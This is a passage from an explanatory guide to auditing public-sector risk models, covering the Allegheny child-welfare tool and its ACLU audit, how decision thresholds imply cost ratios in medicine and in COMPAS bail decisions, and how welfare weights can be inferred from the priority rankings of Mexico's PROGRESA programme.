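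Chouldechova and colleagues also propose an "oracle test", in which an auditor supposes that the model predicts its target perfectly and asks which objections would remain. The objection that the model gets removals wrong would disappear, but the objection that judges remove some children from homes where poverty was the main problem would not. The test is a quick way to separate objections to a model's accuracy from objections to its target. The developers acknowledge that removal may match maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others.

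The wording of a target can hide this problem. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates the probability of "safety issues so significant" that a judge will order a removal within two years. This is the same target, but the description treats the judge's order as proof of danger. An auditor should describe the target by what the database records, which here is a foster care placement.

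An agency may also have chosen the wrong kind of outcome to predict. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that earlier reviews and design workshops repeatedly criticised child-welfare models for predicting maltreatment and overlooking families' strengths.

A score can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose two groups of 100 families live in identical conditions, and 10% of investigations end in a removal. If a county investigates all of the first group because their scores are high, but only 30 of the second because their scores are low, it will record ten removals in the first group and three in the second. A model trained on all 200 families would predict more than three times as much risk for the first group.

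The Allegheny developers avoided this mistake by training their model only on families that the county had investigated. In the example, both groups would then have a removal rate of 10%. But the developers could not observe the outcome for many of the families the county had not investigated, who made up 52% of reports before the tool was introduced. Some feedback also remains possible, because a family with a high score is more likely to face a second investigation if someone reports it again within the two years.

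The effect is stronger if the people who decide the outcome can see the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors a risk score increased foster-care placements among the children with the highest predicted risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, so the extra placements may have protected children. But anyone who later trained a model on these placements would be training it partly on the earlier score. Allegheny limits this risk by not showing scores to the investigators who visit families.

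Scores can push recorded outcomes down as well. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states and found that using such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by about 1%. If the invented county's home visits work, they will prevent some of the admissions that the model predicted, so some sound predictions will look like mistakes. An auditor should therefore separate outcomes recorded before the model's launch from those recorded after it, and find out who saw the scores.

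### The Allegheny audit

In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues published an audit of the Allegheny tool, which they summarise in *The Devil is in the Details*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). At their request, the county gave them de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables on each family. This was almost the same data the developers used for the tool's second version. They also received the weights for several versions and three months of scores from early 2021. They mostly analysed the version in use in July 2021, because they had no training data for the first version or for the third, which had replaced it by the time they published. They asked the county twice for comments on their findings and had received none when the paper came out.

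In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers described the cut-off they used to select features for the first version as "rather arbitrary". This suggested examining the cut-off, which could determine whether a parent's mental health diagnosis counted towards an investigation.

**How the scores are shown.** The model estimates a probability for each child, but the call screener never sees it. The developers divided the probabilities into 20 equal bands, so a child with a score of 20 is in the top 5% of the test data. They later wrote that the 1–20 scale was "not a principled decision". On this scale, two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 enter foster care, though the score may sound close to certain.

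The screener also sees only one result for the whole household. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrules it. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least seven years old, the tool recommends no investigation. Otherwise, the screener sees the highest score of any child.

The auditors give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old. The county could have shown the screener that child's score of 5, the family's highest score of 18, all three scores or a label for the household. Under the county's actual rule, the family counts as high risk.

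Taking the maximum of siblings' scores makes high scores more common. The scale is built so that about 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). The true figure is lower because siblings share much of their history, but it is still above 15%.

The auditors tested the tool with six combinations of score and outcome, none of which required retraining. The score could be each child's own, that of the child named as the alleged victim, the household's highest or the household label. The outcome could be the removal of the individual child or of any child on the referral. The tool often performed best when the auditors measured it as the developers had, with individual scores and individual outcomes. When they used the household rules that screeners worked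 with, they sometimes found less accurate rankings, more false positives and larger racial differences.

Under the household label, 33% of Black households in the test data would have been classified as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if records listed at least one person on the referral as Black. Family size does not explain the gap, since Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

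The county looked beyond the alleged victim because its staff already had to assess every child on a referral, and because it considered the choice of which child to label as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". These are good reasons not to show only the victim's score, but they don't explain why the screener should see the maximum instead of all the scores, which would also cover every child.

**What the model uses.** To test the features, the auditors retrained the model without certain kinds of data and compared the versions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The developers had used AUC to choose their model, so the auditors were applying the county's own standard.

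Removing juvenile probation records lowered the model's AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Out of 1,000 pairs made up of a child who entered foster care and one who did not, the model would give the higher score to the child who entered care in about 737 pairs instead of 739. But 27% of Black households had a member who had been on juvenile probation, compared with 9% of other households, and removing the data reduced the share of affected households with a high-risk label by more than 10%.

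The county's stated aim was to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". The developers add that screeners could already look up these records but had no time to read them all, and used them inconsistently. A father's recent criminal record might decide one child's referral, while a screener ignored the same fact in another. These problems are a serious argument for using a model, but a weaker one for including every database in it, since the model would apply a smaller set of facts just as consistently.

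The AUC comparison also has limits, because AUC averages over every pair of children and can stay almost the same even when many scores near 18 change. Other features may carry some of the same information as the ones the auditors removed. Before dropping the probation data, a county would want to know how many of the children who later entered foster care would no longer get a high-risk label, and how many other families would avoid an investigation. An auditor with the retrained model can count both. The similar AUCs do show that the county did not need the data to get about the same accuracy, as the developers measured it. The two models are an example of model multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate but treat people differently.

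The auditors used another method for behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction services. They compared people whose features were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record. People scored between 0 and 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had one. Retraining without these records also changed the AUC by less than 0.01. Matching needs no retraining, and it is easier to explain to a family than a change in AUC. Like the home-visit county's files, the behavioural health records probably leave out families who pay for private care.

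Some of the tool's features are permanent because they record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A night in jail 20 years ago counts even if the charge never led to a conviction. The jail feature applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others, and at least one of the benefits features applied to 97% of Black households and 80% of others. Without any of these features, the AUC was again 0.737. Among referrals with records for five or more people, the gap between the shares of Black and other households that the tool would recommend investigating fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

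Besides testing a model without jail records, an auditor could test a version that ignores records more than, for example, five years old. This would show whether older records improve predictions made with recent ones. If the time limit makes predictions no worse and a county still chooses to count records forever, it has made a judgement about how long a person's past should count.

### What a rerun leaves open

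Retraining shows what a choice does, but auditors have to find the reason for it in the design records. For example, Allegheny may have chosen the household maximum because it thought overlooking one child in danger was worse than investigating a family unnecessarily, or a programmer may have chosen it only to fit one number on a screen.

The choice of what to rerun is also a value judgement. The ACLU auditors explored the data and documents, then selected three values to examine: treating families as risky by association, preferring more data, and marking people permanently. All three concern burdens on families. Auditors who worried more about children whom the county fails to protect might have tested a lower threshold, or a version that added details of the current allegation, which the model does not use. They would have reported different numbers from the same data, and could have been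 just as correct.

It also matters what a tool is compared with. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares Allegheny County's decisions before and after it introduced its tool. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, although across all referrals the gap later widened again. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

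This is consistent with the audit. The tool may have made decisions more equal than screeners did alone, even if a different version would have made them more equal still. A county needs the comparison with its old practice to decide whether to have a tool, and the comparison with other designs to decide how to design one. An auditor who reports only one of these comparisons should say why.

### Whether a score changes the decision

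A value judgement in a score affects people only if somebody acts on the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, often did not act on the scores. The county's tool resembles Allegheny's and gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will enter foster care within two years. The county randomly chose which screening teams could see the scores. The researchers studied transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 referrals, some with scores and some without.

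Teams that had a score looked at it after reaching a provisional decision. If the score matched their decision, they moved on. They ignored mid-range scores, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When an extreme score conflicted with their decision, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the model put too much weight on a family's past. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both cases, a high score (16 in one, 20 in the other) led the team to follow up a report it had provisionally decided to dismiss.

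The caseworkers also misunderstood what the screen showed. It gave the share of children at each score who entered foster care, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but they discussed only the score. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised it, although the developers had left criminal records out of the model. An auditor could therefore have correctly reported that omission as a value built into the model, but not as one that the county applied in these meetings.

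The study is small and covers one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Its results also fit a process where the score is only advice, but Allegheny's high-risk label changes what happens by default. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool's effects were concentrated among the highest-scoring referrals. Even for those referrals, supervisors overruled nearly one in four "mandatory" investigations in early data. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had the final say on enrolment but changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

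An auditor can use an agency's logs to measure how cut-offs and defaults affect decisions, by comparing decisions on people just below and just above each cut-off and counting how often staff overrule the default, and in whose favour. The results indicate which design choices deserve the most attention. In Allegheny, for example, a behavioural health record that raises a child's score from 17 to 18 can trigger an investigation by default, while one that raises it from 8 to 11 may not change what the screener does.

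## Working out how the model weighs one kind of error against another

If a cut-off changes what staff do, an auditor can use it to estimate the agency's cost ratio, which is how many false positives the agency treats as just as bad as one false negative.

### From a threshold to a cost ratio

Suppose a resident of the home-visit county needs help with probability *p*. If the county stays away, it misses someone in need with probability *p*. If it visits, the visit is unnecessary with probability 1 − *p*. Visiting is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying away is greater:

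*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary visit

At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, because that is where the county is indifferent between visiting and staying away. Dividing both sides by *t* and by the cost of an unnecessary visit gives:

cost ratio = cost of a miss ÷ cost of an unnecessary visit = (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for machine learning, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Under this rule, a threshold of 50% implies that the ratio of the cost of a false negative to that of a false positive is 1, and a threshold of 20% implies a ratio of 4.

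Each cost in the formula is a difference between acting and not acting. A visit takes an hour of a nurse's time even when the resident needs it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly treats detention as having a cost even when it prevents a crime. If a needed visit does five times as much good as any visit costs, the county should visit people whose risk is above 20%. The cost ratio is then 4 rather than 5, because missing someone who needs a visit loses that good but saves the cost of the visit.

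The county flags people who score 60% but not those who score 10%. Flagging at 60% makes sense if a miss is at least 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2/3, times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Not flagging at 10% makes sense if a miss is at most 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, times as bad. Any ratio from 2/3 to 9 fits both decisions, so the auditor cannot tell whether the county considers a miss worse than an unnecessary visit. Finer scores would make the range much narrower. If the lowest flagged score were 35% and the highest unflagged score 34%, the ratio would be about 1.9.

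The cost ratio should be inferred from the people close to the threshold, not from the total numbers of errors. Dividing the county's 320 false positives by its 120 false negatives gives 2.7. If twice as many people scored 10%, the county would have 240 false negatives and the result would fall to 1.3, although the threshold and the county's values were the same. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) shows why people close to the threshold matter, using a cost ratio of 4, where one false negative counts as much as four false positives. In one risk category, treating everyone would produce six false positives and treating no one would produce two false negatives, which count as eight, so treatment is better. In a lower category, the figures are five and one, and the one false negative counts as only four, so it is better not to treat.

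### Thresholds in medicine

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to judge whether a test or model is worth using. In decision curve analysis, they treat the threshold as a stated exchange rate between two harms and calculate the "net benefit" of acting on the model:

net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain the method in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, using a hypothetical study of men whose blood tests suggest possible prostate cancer. One in ten has the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a risk threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

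Their example includes a second test that catches 40% of high-grade cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, it would find 40 cancers and lead to 90 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone would find all 100 cancers, with 900 unnecessary biopsies. The formula gives these net benefits per 1,000 men:

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men who test positive |
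|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52.6 | 35.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 17.5 |

A net benefit of 30 is as good as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. A doctor who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should biopsy everyone, while one who considers it nine times as bad should use the test, even though they agree about how accurate the test is. Vickers and colleagues also include a prediction model in the example. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. Biopsying everyone is better only at thresholds below 2% or 3%, which would mean counting a missed cancer as at least 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues consider that hard to justify for prostate biopsies, which are painful and can cause sepsis.

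Researchers sometimes state the ratio first, so the auditor doesn't have to infer it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) concerns whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order or out of sequence. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the normal order counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping one in it. The threshold for keeping a kidney in order is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67%. The paper also specifies six other ratios, from 0.1 to 9, for readers who disagree with 0.5.

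But a threshold may come from a statistical rule. *Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone (4–10 ng/mL)*, a small study of another prostate cancer model, used a cut-off of 30% derived from the Youden index, a rule that minimises the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. At that threshold, the model had a net benefit of 0.049 in the training data, compared with −0.088 for biopsying everyone. A 30% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, but the index doesn't take into account the pain of a biopsy or the danger of the cancer. An auditor should report the 2.3 ratio as a consequence of the rule and ask whether any doctor would defend it.

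### COMPAS and the judge's threshold

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scales that US criminal justice agencies use to assess people's risk of reoffending and their needs, such as treatment for drug use. Northpointe, now part of equivant, first developed it in 1998. It is best known for a dispute over racial fairness, but it also shows how hard it can be to work out the relative weight given to each kind of error when the scores are not probabilities.

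A COMPAS risk score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks a person against a "norm group" of other offenders. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), someone who scores 4 looks less risky than 60% of the group and riskier than 30%. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The agency chooses the norm group, so the same person could be medium risk compared with people on probation and low risk compared with people in prison. A score of 4 does not mean a 40% risk, so putting 40% into the formula would give a meaningless answer.

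An auditor first needs to know how often people with each score reoffend. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services found rearrest rates of 16.9% for low-risk probation cases, 32.7% for medium-risk cases and 53.8% for high-risk cases. A probation office that closely supervised only medium- and high-risk people would therefore be treating a failure to closely supervise someone who is later rearrested as about 2.1 to 4.9 times as bad as closely supervising someone who isn't. If it closely supervised only high-risk people, the ratio would be about 0.9 to 2.1.

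In 2024 Engel and colleagues argued that COMPAS is biased against defendants of every race. They used ProPublica's data on 5,759 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and tested their argument on 1,440 of them, of whom 514 committed a new crime within two years. If a judge had jailed everyone who scored 4 or more, 577 people would have gone to jail who did not reoffend, and the judge would have released only 73 who did. With a cut-off of 7, the numbers would have been 239 and 275. The total number of errors was lowest at a cut-off of 9. Engel and colleagues conclude that a judge who uses any lower cut-off, and takes the score at face value, is harsher than accuracy would justify, and that nothing in the score warns the judge of this. (They describe 4 as medium risk and 7 as high, but in Northpointe's guide those bands start at 5 and 8.)

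The 540 defendants who scored 4, 5 or 6 are a better guide to how the two errors are weighed than the total errors of 577 and 73, whose ratio of about 8 is misleading. Of these defendants, 338 did not reoffend and 202 did, so a judge who jails them all must consider a missed reoffender at least 1.7 times as bad as an unnecessary jailing. That still favours jail, but less strongly than a ratio of 8 would. Engel and colleagues' own simulations show why the totals mislead. A low threshold produces far more false positives when most defendants have a low risk than when risk is evenly spread.

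To correct the bias, the researchers trained a neural network for each possible cut-off to predict when the COMPAS-based decision would be wrong, and replaced that decision with the more accurate one. On average, the corrected system released 761 of the 926 people who did not reoffend, but jailed only 201 of the 514 who did. More than two-thirds of its decisions were correct at almost any cut-off.

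This correction makes the judge's cut-off almost irrelevant, because it counts both kinds of error equally whatever cut-off the judge chooses. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that maximising accuracy is a value judgement, and say that legislators or courts should choose the balance. Accuracy is also a weak guide here, because the cut-off of 7 produced 514 errors, the same number as releasing everyone would have.

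The developer says its tools only inform decisions. equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* stresses that only a judge issues a sentence and that judges weigh many other factors. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because Engel and colleagues had to assume a cut-off and a judge who follows it. But Northpointe chose the names of the bands, and a judge who reads "medium risk" may not realise that about two-thirds of New York's medium-risk cases had no rearrest.

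### When the budget sets the threshold

If the home-visit county chose 60% only because it has staff for 800 visits, visiting people who score 60% still suggests that its cost ratio is at least 2/3. But the county might also visit people who score 10% if it had the staff, so the upper limit of 9 no longer holds.

Moon and Guha (2026) describe this kind of ranking in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. An agency serves the highest category first, then the next, until it runs out of money partway through one of them. With 1,000 visits, the county would reach all 800 people who score 60% and 200 of the 1,200 who score 10%. An auditor who treated this cutoff as a value judgement would now put the cost ratio at 9 or more, although only the budget had changed.

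The budget also affects how groups compare. Moon and Guha apply their model to shelter data from a large North American city. If there were permanent housing for only 5% of the people in shelters and families came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get housing, making a refugee's chance 26% higher. If the city instead gave families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the difference would be 13%. A gap of about one percentage point looks small to a policymaker, but someone waiting for housing may care more about the relative chance.

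To find out whether the budget set the threshold, an auditor can compare the threshold with staffing over time. If the county lowered the threshold in the month it hired more visitors, capacity is the likely explanation. If the county has staff for 1,000 visits but makes only 800, it has probably decided that the other 200 are not worth making. The auditor can also ask managers whom they would visit if they could make 200 more visits. If the budget covered only 800 visits, whoever set it also made a value judgement, but about home visits compared with other uses of the money.

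Limited capacity also changes how much good a model does. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) propose calculating net benefit after applying the capacity limit. Their example is a hospital with only three intensive care beds. If the model flags five patients, the ordinary formula counts benefits for patients who never get a bed.

### Inaccurate scores and overruled recommendations

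The formula requires true probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave a model's AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and would probably refuse a biopsy. Scores can also be too high. If the developer counted each person in need three times in training, someone with a 25% risk would score 50%, and an apparently neutral threshold of 50% would imply that missing a person in need is three times as bad as flagging someone who is not.

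The auditor should therefore find out what share of people just above and just below the threshold actually needed help, and use those shares in the formula instead of the scores. If the two calculations disagree, both are worth reporting, because the one based on outcomes describes what the county did, while the one based on scores is closer to what it thought it was doing.

Staff may also overrule the recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in four Utah counties, where some judges' case files included the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. In the cases where judges had the assessment, it recommended release without cash bail 64% of the time, and judges imposed bail in 72% of the cases with that recommendation. A cost ratio calculated from the recommendations would make these courts look much more lenient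 than they were. The auditor can check for this by repeating the calculation with the final decisions, although judges also know things that the score leaves out.

Another option is to compare staff with the model while varying how bad each kind of error is assumed to be. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) did this for assumptions ranging from one false negative being as bad as 100 false positives to the reverse. It found that judges alone did better than the assessment alone when a false positive was assumed to be about as bad as a false negative, or worse than one. Someone who prefers the assessment therefore has to defend the view that false negatives are worse.

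### When the same error costs people different amounts

A single threshold treats all misses as equally bad and all unnecessary visits as equally bad. But a visit that is a mild nuisance to one resident may terrify another who has lost a child to foster care. Patients also differ. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with young children, who wants to find any cancer early, with one who hates invasive procedures. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) objects that standard decision curves hold the value of a true positive fixed even when patients feel differently about the burdens of treatment. The inferred ratio is at best an average, and it may not match any patient's view.

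To see how much it matters that the same error harms some people more than others, an auditor can interview people who experienced each kind of error, then recalculate net benefit with separate ratios for those who described very different harms. If the best threshold hardly changes, a single threshold may be good enough. How much a benefit to one person should count compared with the same benefit to another (the welfare weight) is a separate question.

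Some people don't think in terms of cost ratios. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that aversion to risk, or views about what people deserve, can also affect a threshold. For example, a judge may believe that no gain in public safety justifies jailing a harmless person. An auditor can ask how many prevented crimes would change the judge's mind. If the judge says no number would, any ratio calculated from past decisions misdescribes the judge's reasons.

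### Risk and the difference an action makes

A threshold also depends on how well the action it triggers works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. For a drug that reduces the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%. The formula gives cost ratios of 9 and 19, although both thresholds rest on the same judgement about the two harms. An auditor comparing hospitals therefore needs to know what each one does for the patients it flags.

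The problem is worse when an action helps some people much more than others. Risk scores usually predict what will happen without intervention, and the people at highest risk may not be the ones whom intervention helps most. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which take account of what would happen under each possible decision. For bail, this gives four types of defendant. Suppose a court counts a rearrest as a cost of 1 and cash bail itself as a cost of 0.2:

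| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given bail? | Cost of release | Cost of bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 0 | 0.2 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1 | 0.2 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 1.2 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.2 |

With this weighting, bail is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of rearrest by more than 20 percentage points. The court should release a defendant whose risk bail would cut from 60% to 55%, and impose bail on one whose risk it would cut from 30% to 5%, even though the first would have the higher risk score.

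An ordinary risk threshold is a special case of this framework. It assumes that a rearrest after bail adds no further loss, which few judges would accept if asked. Under that assumption, bail has a loss of 0.2 for all four types, and the court should impose it on anyone whose risk if released is above 20%, including both of these defendants.

Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, an extra loss when a court imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Nobody can observe the same defendant both released and on bail, so the researchers have to assume that the losses from the actual and alternative outcomes add up. Oddly, their formula can therefore assign some regret to releasing a safe defendant, because bail would have ended well too. They also assume that a rearrest after bail counts for no more than one after release, and possibly less. A victim might well disagree,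 but the assumption is explicit and so can be disputed.

When the researchers applied the framework to the Utah trial, these values affected whether it favoured showing judges the assessment. The greater the loss assigned to bail, the stronger the case for showing the assessment, because judges who did not see it were harsher. The researchers have not built a triage score for courts to use, and they leave the choice of values to decision-makers. An auditor can still ask an agency for the same numbers: the losses it assigns to the action, to a bad outcome with and without the action, and to any regret.

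To check whether people at higher risk benefit more from a service, the auditor needs to compare similar people who did and did not receive it, preferably from a randomised trial. Comparing people just above and just below a threshold is also fair, but it only shows the benefit at that level of risk. If home visits prevented more admissions among people who scored 10% than among those who scored 60%, the county would be sending its visitors to the wrong people, whatever its cost ratio.

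## Inferring whose benefit counts from the order in which people are ranked

The county could still defend sending its visitors to people who gain less if it cared more about those people. An agency may put a group first because the group's members benefit more from the service or because the agency gives their benefits more weight, and the list looks the same in both cases. To tell which, an auditor has to estimate the group's welfare weight (how much the agency counts its members' benefits), and that requires knowing how much each kind of person gains.

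Suppose 100 home visits prevent ten admissions among residents who live alone and four among residents who live with family, and the county gives both groups the same priority. That looks neutral. But the county is treating ten prevented admissions in one group as worth no more than four in the other:

10 × weight on people living alone = 4 × weight on people living with family

The weight on people living alone is therefore 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4, relative to the others. If the county put them first, the auditor would learn only that their weight is above 0.4. It might be 0.5, which would mean the county put people living alone first even though it counted their benefits half as much as the others'. Someone who saw only the list would probably accuse the county of favouring people living alone.

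### From a ranking to welfare weights

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to do this calculation with many characteristics and several kinds of benefit at once. They model a policy as if it ranked households by how much welfare it would produce by serving them. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's benefits, each multiplied by a welfare weight, so the value of serving household *i* is:

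*V*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*b*₁ × gain in outcome 1 + *b*₂ × gain in outcome 2 + … + *a*)

The welfare weight *w*ᵢ depends on characteristics such as income or ethnicity. Each *b* is the value of one unit of an outcome, such as a day of a child's illness. The term *a* is the value of providing the service regardless of its effect on outcomes.

The researchers first predict how much each household on the list would gain from the service, using a randomised trial to estimate the service's effect on each outcome for different kinds of household.

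The second step is to find the weights that best explain the list. No set of weights will reproduce a real ranking exactly, so the model adds a random error to each household's value. With the error distribution that the researchers chose, the probability that household A ranks above household B is:

exp(*V*_A) ÷ (exp(*V*_A) + exp(*V*_B))

If A's value is 2 and B's is 1.5, A has a 62% probability of ranking higher. The model calculates the same kind of probability for each household against all those below it, and multiplies the results to get the likelihood of the whole list. A computer then searches for the values of *w* and *b* that make the actual list most likely, with *a* fixed at 1 to set the scale. If the auditor knows only who received the service, the method can treat recipients and non-recipients as the two levels of a list, though the estimates will usually be less precise.

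This inference works only if some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not the welfare weight the policy gives it. In the county, distance from a pharmacy might be such a characteristic. Two residents who live alone, one near a pharmacy and one far away, would have the same welfare weight but different gains, and the auditor could see how strongly the ranking responds to that difference. Without any such characteristic, an auditor could explain every ranking by welfare weights alone, as if gains did not matter.

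### Mexico's PROGRESA

The researchers tested their method on PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico's government launched in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they met conditions such as regular school attendance and visits to the doctor. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, administrators randomly chose 320 to start in summer 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Within each village, a poverty score determined which households had priority.

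Björkegren and colleagues analysed the ranking of 7,767 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced illness by 0.165 days per young child, but it hardly changed school absences. Indigenous households gained the most, especially in consumption.

The table shows how each characteristic changed a household's priority under the original score, and the welfare weight the method inferred after accounting for gains. It also shows the weights implied by a new score the government adopted in 2003, and the weights Mexican residents chose in a 2023 survey. The paper reports these results as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

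| Characteristic | Priority, 1999 | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' weight, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +83% | −16% | +6% | +7% |
| Twice the income | −15% | −12% | −5% | −5% |
| One more member | +12% | +11% | +9% | +2% |
| Head ten years older | −18% | −15% | −1% | +4% |
| Head completed middle school | −63% | −52% | −34% | −6% |

The original score gave indigenous households much higher priority, but a policy that counted everyone's gains equally would have given them even more. Their implied weight is therefore lower than that of other households (95% confidence interval 4% to 20% lower). A later summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), gives the same results read directly from the logarithms, with about 60% for the higher ranking and 0.17 for the lower weight.

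The negative weight on indigenous households depends on how the analysis is done. It became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only the list of who was eligible. Leaving consumption out gave results close to the raw ranking. The safer conclusion is that larger gains in consumption can explain much of the priority that indigenous households received. It is much less certain that the programme also slightly disfavoured them.

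Choosing between pesos and logarithms is itself a value judgement. On a logarithmic scale, an extra 100 pesos counts for more in a poor household than in a rich one, even before the method estimates any welfare weights. The table's 12% reduction for a household with twice the income is therefore in addition to that difference.

In the same estimates, about 55% of the programme's value, on average, came from providing the transfer at all, and about 45% from the rise in consumption. Less than 1% came from health and schooling, although official documents emphasised both. An auditor should hesitate before concluding that officials did not care about them, because the estimate for sick days is so imprecise that the value the policy implied for avoiding them could be higher or lower than the value parents placed on it.

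That comparison with parents is needed because families decide how to spend the money. If the programme's designers had agreed with families' choices, they would have cared only about how far the money eased a family's budget, and the method would have found no additional weight on any particular outcome. It found a large additional weight on consumption, so Björkegren and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the policy deferred to families. They suggest that the designers may have worried that parents would spend too little on their children, and so favoured households that would spend the transfer rather than save it.

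For the survey, the researchers asked 429 residents to choose between hypothetical households and outcomes. They describe the residents' weights as similar to the programme's. The two agree in direction on income, household size and education, but not always in magnitude. Residents gave a household 6% less weight if its head had finished middle school, while the 1999 score implied 52% less. The residents' weights on income and household size were too imprecise to rule out zero. Residents also valued children's health more than the policy implied. Even if a survey should determine the weights, this one took place more than 20 years after the government designed the score.

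The method is more convincing when it compares two versions of a policy, because many of its assumptions are then the same for both. In 2003 the government changed the score to give higher priority to older and smaller households. The new score implied a small positive weight on indigenous households but reduced the extra weight on poor ones. An agency that plans to update a priority model could run the same comparison before switching.

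The method can also run in reverse, starting with values and working out who would be served. If only schooling had counted, PROGRESA would have favoured *richer* households, and average absences would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child. If only health had counted, average illness would have fallen from 0.645 to 0.600 days per child. These differences in the averages are modest, but different families would have received the money.

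### What the auditor needs

Inferring a policy's values from a ranking requires people to differ in how much they benefit. If everyone gained the same amount, the ranking would show who had priority but not which outcomes carried weight in the policy. Some of the differences in benefit must also come from characteristics that do not affect people's welfare weights. For PROGRESA, the researchers assumed that characteristics such as the number of men aged 55 or over, or of women aged 20 to 34, affected a household's gains but not its welfare weight.

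Björkegren and colleagues explain how this assumption can mislead. Officials may want to help the neediest families, however those families spend the money. If the data omit need, and needy families spend more of a grant on food, the method may make the policy appear to value food consumption. PROGRESA's score used housing materials and occupation, which the researchers left out of the welfare weights in their main analysis, so some of the weight on consumption could have arisen this way. Few of their conclusions changed when they tried other sets of characteristics, which is reassuring but cannot rule out the influence of an unrecorded factor.

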